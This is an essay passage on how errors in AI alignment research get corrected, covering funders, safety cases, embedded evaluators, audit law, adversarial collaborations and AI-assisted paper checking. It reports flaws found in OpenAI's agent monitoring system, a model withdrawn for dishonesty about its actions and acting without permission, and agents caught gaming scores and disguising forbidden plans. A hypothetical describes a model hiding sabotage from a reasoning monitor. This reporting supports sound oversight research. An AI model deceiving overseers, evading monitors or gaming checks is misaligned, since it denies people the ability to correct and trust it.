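A funder's mistake can misdirect a whole set of projects. ARIA originally assumed that it would have to pay for specialized AI systems. ARIA reports in its revised program description that it moved £18 million from that work to mathematical tools for checking software and AI systems, because AI had advanced faster than expected. It had also become less hopeful that governments would agree on the safeguards the program was designed for.

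ARIA's pivot depended partly on a chart of METR's first time-horizon estimates. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5, which supported ARIA's decision, but the revision could have lowered the estimate instead. If Dalrymple is wrong that companies will develop the missing capabilities anyway, ARIA has cancelled the team that might have developed them.

This kind of mistake is less serious when other funders disagree and keep paying for the alternative. Alignment research has few large funders, and they often work together. The Alignment Project's backers include ARIA, several government institutes and charities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, which preserves some variety. Still, researchers who want to show that a company's safety method doesn't work may have to apply to a fund that the company supports. Even without a rule against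 such proposals, a dominant funder could unintentionally put people off writing them, as eminent scientists seem to put people off in biomedicine.

A field with few funders can also lose one suddenly. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its views on AI. That November the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed, ending the contest and the funding of many projects, regardless of their quality.

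### Safety cases before training continues

AI companies control the decisions that load-bearing errors would affect. A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, applies the idea earlier, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the scores its actions receive. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

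The proposed procedure, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail, deals with acceptance and uptake directly:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
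4. If a new finding could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company immediately starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

Under the last rule, the company stops the work as soon as it recognizes an error, without a second debate about what to do. The two employees who raised the alarm before the Hugging Face attack had no such rule to invoke.

All the people with a veto work for OpenAI, though, and most of them want the run to succeed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi says he would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too. He thinks the full procedure would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover neither internal use nor public release. OpenAI's *Managing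 frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use, and again before release.

OpenAI has shown that it will stop work. After the attack on another company, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It also no longer relies on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain its strongest models, but it corrected its belief that they were enough only after the attack.

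In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had shown that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is a good sign, but a weak test of the company's restraint. Zvi writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal one because users wouldn't have liked the model. A harder test would be a model that customers want and whose only problem is a flaw in the safety argument.

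OpenAI has proposed that all AI developers be required to show adequate safeguards at agreed capability levels before going further, because a company that stops alone may lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

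### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could detect errors that people without such access would never see. Whether anyone else learns of the errors depends on the terms of the evaluators' agreements with the companies.

In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has repaired all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work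 ended, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. The evaluators took at most three weeks to find and demonstrate the flaws for OpenAI, but other developers with similar monitors had to wait for the summary, which may be too general to help them.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

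Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted information. The METR employees still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's approval to publish.

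OpenAI's agreements of November 16, with METR and three other organizations, are narrower. Apollo Research will have six people in the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of employee-level access, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

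Employees may also hesitate to speak freely. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in September after an investigation into their contacts with an outside safety researcher. The company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The firings give their former colleagues a new reason to be careful with outsiders, whichever side is right.

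Anthropic will directly pay its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

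### Illinois's audit law

All these arrangements are voluntary, but in July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), which is too late for the shortest AI timelines. California and New York have no such requirement.

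The Illinois law is stricter about conflicts of interest than the voluntary schemes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Lawyers may have to settle whether a joint business group like Accenture and Anthropic's counts as a financial interest. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

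The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold, these are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, so developers may worry more about the published summary than the fine.

Annual audits have the same gap as annual grant reviews, because an error that appears just after one audit may not be audited for a year. Even then, the auditor may not be looking for it. Latham & Watkins call the requirement a compliance audit, while Crowell & Moring describe it as an examination of the risks and the measures against them. A company that promised to run the faulty lie detector before every release, and did so, would pass a compliance audit. To find the error, the auditor would also have to check whether the detector works.

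## Public cruxes, adversarial collaborations and bets

An auditor who shows that a lie detector doesn't work still has to convince the people who believe in it. In the earlier example, the original group defended its detector by replying that the student's model was too small. Suppose the group had written in its paper that it would give up the detector if accuracy fell below 70% on answers of equal length, in any model above a stated size. The student would have known which model to use, and the group would have had no easy reply to her result. Whether accuracy fell below 70% would have been a public crux, which is a question stated openly in advance whose answer would change the mind of at least one side in a dispute.

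Nobody can force researchers to honor a crux, but readers can compare what they promised with what they say later, so going back on it does some damage to their reputation. Without a written promise, someone whose prediction fails can nearly always find a reason why the test was unfair, and may sincerely believe it. Agreeing on the test in advance also matters because two camps that each choose their own methods can both go on collecting support indefinitely. Mudrik (2025) describes a finding from consciousness research that an experiment's methods predicted which theory it would support, whatever the result.

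### Finding a double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. One belief is a crux for another if changing your mind about the first would change your mind about the second. A double crux is a crux that two people share while disagreeing about whether it is true.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben work for an AI company that wants to let its newest model edit the company's software. A monitoring program reads the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Ana thinks the monitoring makes the plan safe, and Ben disagrees.

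1. They make the disagreement specific. "Is the model safe?" is too vague, so they ask whether the monitor would catch the model if it tried to plant a security hole.

2. Each looks for a crux. Ana says she is confident because the monitor has found no bad intentions in 10,000 tasks. Ben says a million clean tasks wouldn't persuade him, because the model might plan sabotage without writing the plan down. The clean record is therefore a crux for Ana at most.

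3. They try Ben's worry instead. Ana agrees that if the model can carry out sabotage without revealing it in its written reasoning, the monitor is useless and she would oppose the plan. Ben agrees that if the model can't, he would accept it. They have found a double crux.

4. They turn it into an experiment. In a sealed-off copy of the software, they will tell the model to plant a hole in each of 200 programs and keep any sign of it out of its reasoning. If it gets more than ten past the monitor, Ana will change her mind, and if it gets no more than two past, Ben will. Anything in between means a second round.

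5. Each imagines losing. Ben realizes that he would suspect the model of failing on purpose, so they agree to train it to do well at the task before they count its successes.

The last step matters a lot because Ben's objection would have looked like an excuse if he had thought of it after the results came in. METR and Anthropic had a similar disagreement about whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and an agreed threshold might have settled part of it.

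The evidence for double crux is mostly the experience of people who teach it. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, calls his account "preliminary/tentative". A reader of an earlier essay, *Double crux*, suspected that the crux itself might contribute little, and that the method may help mainly because it gives people a goal other than winning. That seems plausible for a private conversation, but less plausible as an explanation of why a written threshold would restrain two research groups with careers to protect.

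### Kahneman's rules for adversaries

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual way scientists argue in journals, with a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. He proposed adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design and run a study together. In 2001 he published a set of rules for such collaborations with Ralph Hertwig, his opponent in a dispute over why people misjudge certain probabilities, and Barbara Mellers, the arbiter.

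Under these rules, the arbiter controls the data. Before the study, each side records which results would change its mind at least somewhat, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another experiment, because people become very good at spotting a study's flaws once they dislike its results. The two sides then write one paper together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. If one side pulls out, the arbiter can publish with the other. They also agree on deadlines, because delays cause conflict.

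An earlier collaboration worked well. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed experiments together and traced much of the conflict to a difference in instructions that neither would have found easily by reading the other's papers. Erez's experimenters had only told people their goals, while Latham's had also explained the reasons for them.

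Adversarial collaborations produce better experiments more often than they change minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results had favored the other side, though five thought their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but better in quality, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. These figures probably make adversarial collaboration look better than it is, because everyone who answered came from a project that was finished or nearly finished.

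### The test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known adversarial collaboration compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself. Its supporters expect that network to be mainly at the back of the brain.

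*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested three predictions that the theories' proponents had agreed on in advance, along with what would count as failure. In the experiment, 256 people saw pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers committed to neither theory recorded the participants' brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, and analyzed the data.

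| What the test examined | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The front is involved | The back is enough | Both areas carried the type of picture; the front carried little or nothing about which way a face was turned |
| How the experience lasts | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Steady activity at the back throughout | Steady activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back; no second burst of the predicted kind at any of 655 at the front |
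| How areas connect | Brief links between the front and areas that recognize pictures | Lasting links within the back | The agreed measure supported neither |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. It is hard to blame on weak instruments, because the same methods found such bursts elsewhere in the brain. Integrated information theory passed the second test, but the lack of lasting links contradicted one of its central claims. The researchers did find brief links to the front in the electrode data, as workspace theory predicted, but this counts for less because they chose that measure after the agreed one had failed.

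Each side interpreted the results differently. Tononi's camp took them as support for its main claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness, while workspace theorists stressed the burst of activity they had predicted when a picture appears. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data and that the neutral researchers declined to give a verdict. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* says that registering the interpretations in advance eliminated after-the-fact rationalization. That claim is too strong because, although registration made the failures plain to outsiders, a camp could still give up a claim about where consciousness happens and keep the rest of its theory, as Ferrante and colleagues had expected.

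Other researchers became more hostile to integrated information theory. In September 2023, three months after the first public presentation of the results, more than a hundred signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's core ideas.

The work took seven years. According to a history by the consortium, ARC-COGITATE, a small group met in Seattle in March 2018, and the first registered plan followed in 2019. Data collection had just begun when the pandemic closed laboratories. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the design in February 2023, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and the consortium presented its findings in New York that June. *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (Quanta Magazine,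 2023) reported that the event "crowned no winners". The paper on the findings then spent 22 months in peer review and revision.

Alignment researchers could avoid some of this delay because they don't need to wait for patients and can post results immediately. They would still have to agree on a study design, and a dispute over the meaning of "deception" could take as long as a dispute over the meaning of consciousness.

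### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two groups of eleven people in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group consisted of experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The "skeptical" group had nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

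The skeptics' median estimate of that chance was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap well, since the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's case well.

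One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expect learning the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical skeptic and a typical member of the concerned group.

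Some arithmetic shows why a bigger effect is hard to get. Suppose the concerned side gives probability p that the answer will be yes, and the skeptics give q. The skeptics' estimate of the risk will become s₁ after a yes and s₀ after a no. If they are consistent, their estimate today is already the average of the two, qs₁ + (1 − q)s₀. The concerned side expects it to become ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀, so the movement it expects from the skeptics is

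(p − q)(s₁ − s₀).

Suppose the concerned side thinks a crux has a 50% chance of resolving positively and the skeptics think it has a 10% chance. If the skeptics would put the risk at 1% after a positive resolution and at zero otherwise, they start at 0.1%, and the concerned side expects them to rise by only 0.4 points. A strong crux needs the two sides to predict different answers and at least one side's forecast of the risk to depend heavily on the answer. The two groups' best cruxes were often about different questions, with the concerned group's mostly about alignment and the skeptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

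The wording of the best crux was also ambiguous. One reader of the post by Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether a criterion about running in many places at once meant restarting lost copies or the much harder task of breaking into secure computing centers. If the participants can't tell either, both sides could claim victory in 2030. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a peer-reviewed version of the work, has a subtitle about the limits of the method.

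The two groups agreed more about the very long run. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong, which affects how fast alignment research must correct its errors.

### A disagreement about the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. In November 2021 they found a smaller question on which their forecasts differed, and they bet reputation instead of money on it. The question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

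In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. This settled the question after three years and eight months, near the end of the time allowed. The two forecasters had worded it loosely in places. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano's explanation that they had sometimes said "end of 2025" and sometimes meant before that year's contest; the result happened to be the same under either deadline.

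The outcome of a related forecast depended on the definition of "hardest problem". In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 for certain combinations of topics. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, but it failed problem 3, which counted that year under his rule. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and both gold-medal systems failed it. If he had always used problem 6, the 2024 result would have gone against this forecast too.

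The gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's lowest figure as on Christiano's, so a reader who had trusted both men's forecasts equally should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the same reader should have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84, or 52%. The result was therefore fairly informative, but only about who forecasts this kind of progress better. Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. This commitment is useful because others can hold him to the number.

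The medal did not settle the larger dispute, since an AI could win gold whether progress was gradual or sudden. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also discussed betting in their published debate on that dispute, but they had trouble finding good questions to bet on. Yudkowsky's view implied few confident predictions about the years before the most dangerous systems arrive, when a bet could still be useful.

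### Betting on which studies will replicate

Prediction markets can estimate whether a claim will hold up before anyone has checked it. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a study replicates, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% chance. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets on psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. For the 41 completed replications, the markets predicted the right outcome 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the traders beforehand. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects and found that the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings, about half of which had replicated. Survey answers correlated with the outcomes almost as closely as market prices did, so a questionnaire may be enough when a market would take too much work.

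Researchers therefore often have a fair idea of which results are weak, even when nobody has said so in print. A funder could use this to decide what to check first. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are false, and a market sorts 73% of both the true and the false ones correctly. It would mark 50 claims as doubtful. A funder that checked those 50 would find about 37 errors, compared with about 25 if it chose 50 claims at random. Either set of checks would cost about $2 million, at the rough estimate of $41,000 per replication given earlier.

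About 13 false claims would still look sound. They would probably include errors that rest on an assumption the whole field shares, because the traders share it too. A market also needs someone to settle the bets. If a funder can't test everything, it can promise to test a random tenth of the claims and refund the bets on the others. For alignment research, the obvious use would be to run a short market on the main findings behind a safety case and test the least trusted ones before release.

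### When a crux doesn't help

Some disputes have no crux that anyone can test in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive evidence about superintelligence would arrive too late to use, and if they are right, rewording the question won't help. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants also disagreed about how to approach the question. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. A single experiment is unlikely to move either group very far.

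People can also lose a clear bet without giving up the belief behind it. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch settled the bet in New York in June 2023, then offered to make the same bet for another 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links his concession to the test of the two theories. His new offer isn't necessarily stubborn, since failing to find something by a deadline doesn't prove that it isn't there.

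Questions that are easy to settle can crowd out important ones. It is easier to settle a bet on a mathematics contest, which has clear rules and a date, than one on whether a training method will keep a smarter model honest. Adversarial collaborations face the same pressure, because they need a test on which every theory makes a prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that this can push researchers towards peripheral predictions that some theorists make with little confidence. One remedy is for both sides to write down, before the test, how much each possible result would change their view on the main question, and to look for a better test if both expect hardly any change.

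Full collaborations are also too slow to use often. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that the field has more than two dozen theories, while each project takes years, costs a great deal and compares only a few. Testing every pair of two dozen theories would take 276 comparisons. Even so, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a plan, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from another project, fixes in advance a statistical method for weighing all the project's predictions together, which the seven-year test lacked.

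A company with a deadline can get much of the benefit by tying the crux to a decision instead of a belief. Ana and Ben's employer could announce that it will keep the model away from its software if more than ten of the 200 attempts get past the monitor. If that happens, the restriction takes effect that day, even if Ana still thinks the test was unfair.

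## Using AI systems to speed up correction

AI progress shortens the time available for alignment, but it might also help researchers correct their errors sooner. An AI system can read hundreds of papers in a day, rerun experiments overnight, and criticize a senior professor's work without the career risk a human researcher might face. The size of the speedup depends on how much of the delay in correction comes from work that AI can do.

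### The human part of the lag

Suppose a correction takes H years of things that only people can do, such as weighing the evidence, changing their minds and getting a decision approved. It also takes W years of work that machines can do, such as running experiments. If AI does that work s times faster, the lag becomes

H + W/s.

Suppose an error lasts ten years, made up of six years of human time and four years of work that machines can do. If machines do that work 20 times faster (s = 20), the four years shrink to about ten weeks and the lag falls to 6.2 years, a reduction of only 38%. Infinitely fast machines would still leave six years. If the same AI progress halves the time to the deadline, more errors will outlast the deadline than before, because the lag has fallen by less than half.

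The division of the lag between human time and work that machines can do matters more than the size of the speed-up. If a ten-year lag consisted of one year of human time and nine years of machine-doable work, the same value of s would cut it to less than a year and a half. Human time probably makes up a smaller share of the lag in alignment research than in medicine or geology, since many alignment experiments run on computers.

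In the lie-detector example, the correction took 33 months. Suppose AI could have done the eleven months of work up to the student's demonstration, and the seven months that other teams spent repeating her test, out of the fourteen the field took to agree. Then W is 18 months and H is the remaining 15. With s = 20, the lag is about 16 months. The second company would remove the detector in July 2028 instead of December 2029, but July is still a month after its irrevocable decision.

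### Finding errors in published papers

AI already speeds up detection. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. The checker first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then filtered out likely false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. When the researchers examined 316 flags by hand, they confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in papers of their own, and the checker caught 60% of them.

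Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers judged that 86 of the 263 could affect a result or mislead readers. That share is probably lower in papers generally, because the researchers sampled only papers with at least one potentially serious flag.

Newer AI systems catch more errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 papers from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning.

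| Test | Caught by the best single system | Caught by all systems pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 72% | 83% (six models) |
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | Not reported |

Litvak's best system cost about 30 cents per paper, whereas the ERROR project in Bern budgeted 2,500 francs per paper. But ERROR's reviewers also check code and data, so they can find mistakes that can't be seen by reading the paper.

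In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked whether they had, because researchers can make a chance result look real by leaving out unfavorable measures.

Pooling models helps less when they miss the same errors. Each of the six models that Nguyen and colleagues pooled caught between 33% and 72% of the errors. Together they missed 17%, but they would have missed fewer than 1% if their misses had been independent. Agreement among six AI reviewers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent ones would be. The models don't necessarily share a blind spot, since some errors may be hard for any reader to catch.

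False alarms are the other weakness. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on papers without planted errors and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the strongest systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are provisional because AI systems also did most of the judging of whether flags were false. Weaker models can be almost useless as a filter. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three freely downloadable models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. A spot check showed that some of these reports were wrong and others trivial.

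People have to sort the real errors from the false alarms. At 4.7 flags a paper, a thousand papers produce 4,700 flags, and at the false-alarm rate Bianchi and colleagues measured, about 790 of them are wrong. If an expert needs half an hour for each flag, sorting them takes 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Using AI to detect errors can therefore add to H.

AI agents can also speed up demonstration by rerunning experiments. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an American company's attempt to reproduce all 168 papers chosen for talks at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. In 92 of them, the agents found at least five claims they could test. They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in eight. Many failures had innocent causes, such as missing files, and four papers relied on AI models no longer available. But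 one paper's method was described as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version had trained 6.31%.

Using AI to catch errors may take the least effort before publication. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports on a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to the same conference. Google had offered an AI tool for checking manuscripts. Of those surveyed, 35% said the tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said it had led them to run more experiments.

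### Automated repair of known faults

Once researchers can measure a fault in a model, AI agents can do much of the work of reducing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
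- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting flaws in a reward
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, the work ran as a loop:

1. Four agents survey the literature, and five others then start looking for a remedy in parallel.
2. Each of the five proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any results.
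3. A monitoring agent reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's behavior.
4. The research agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator scores the result on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if the model's general abilities have clearly fallen.
6. All five agents see the score, and each begins another round. They continue for up to 48 hours or until they stop improving.

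The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raises a model from 40% honest answers to 85% gains 45 of a possible 60 points, which closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks so that a method scores zero overall if any one of them doesn't improve.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also reduced the faults on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

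Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the agents could learn from each attempt, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points above that method's true score.

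On deception, Anthropic's summary compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with six human proposals, which closed 20% on average. Claude's lead over the best human proposal was only 20%.

The successful methods may also have had harmful side effects that the checks missed. All ten reported methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test of general abilities was too imprecise to rule out a drop of that size. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent only reran the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, but in a few, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan.

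The experiment shows that AI can quickly repair a fault that people already know how to measure, but not that it can discover that the measurement is wrong. If the agents had used the faulty lie detector as their benchmark, they could have scored well by training a model to keep its lies short. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using several benchmarks for each fault, after finding that improvement on a single benchmark didn't carry over to new tests. They also note that their method can't start on a fault until someone has built a benchmark for it.

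### When there is no score to improve

Finding a mistaken assumption requires judgment about what to test and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of work on two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of AI use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

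They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed computers, which surprised the project's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a survey beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' judgment was much worse. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed. It would be dangerous to use an agent with this habit to check other people's work, because it could reject a true claim because of one poor experiment.

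The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, which left the errors uncorrected. Poor prioritization seems to have been part of the cause, since the reviews listed the worst problems alongside many small ones.

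Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### How honest automation could mislead

The graders could easily tell that the agents' papers were bad. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI research that looks good and is wrong. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work, and argue that a company could still end up releasing a dangerous system. In their scenario, people and agents together produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. The argument has four premises:

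1. A safety assessment depends on tasks that people are bad at checking.
2. Training and review remove the errors that people notice, and leave the ones they don't.
3. The remaining errors are correlated, because the agents share training data, methods and assumptions.
4. Whoever combines the evidence will underestimate this correlation, so the assessment will be too confident.

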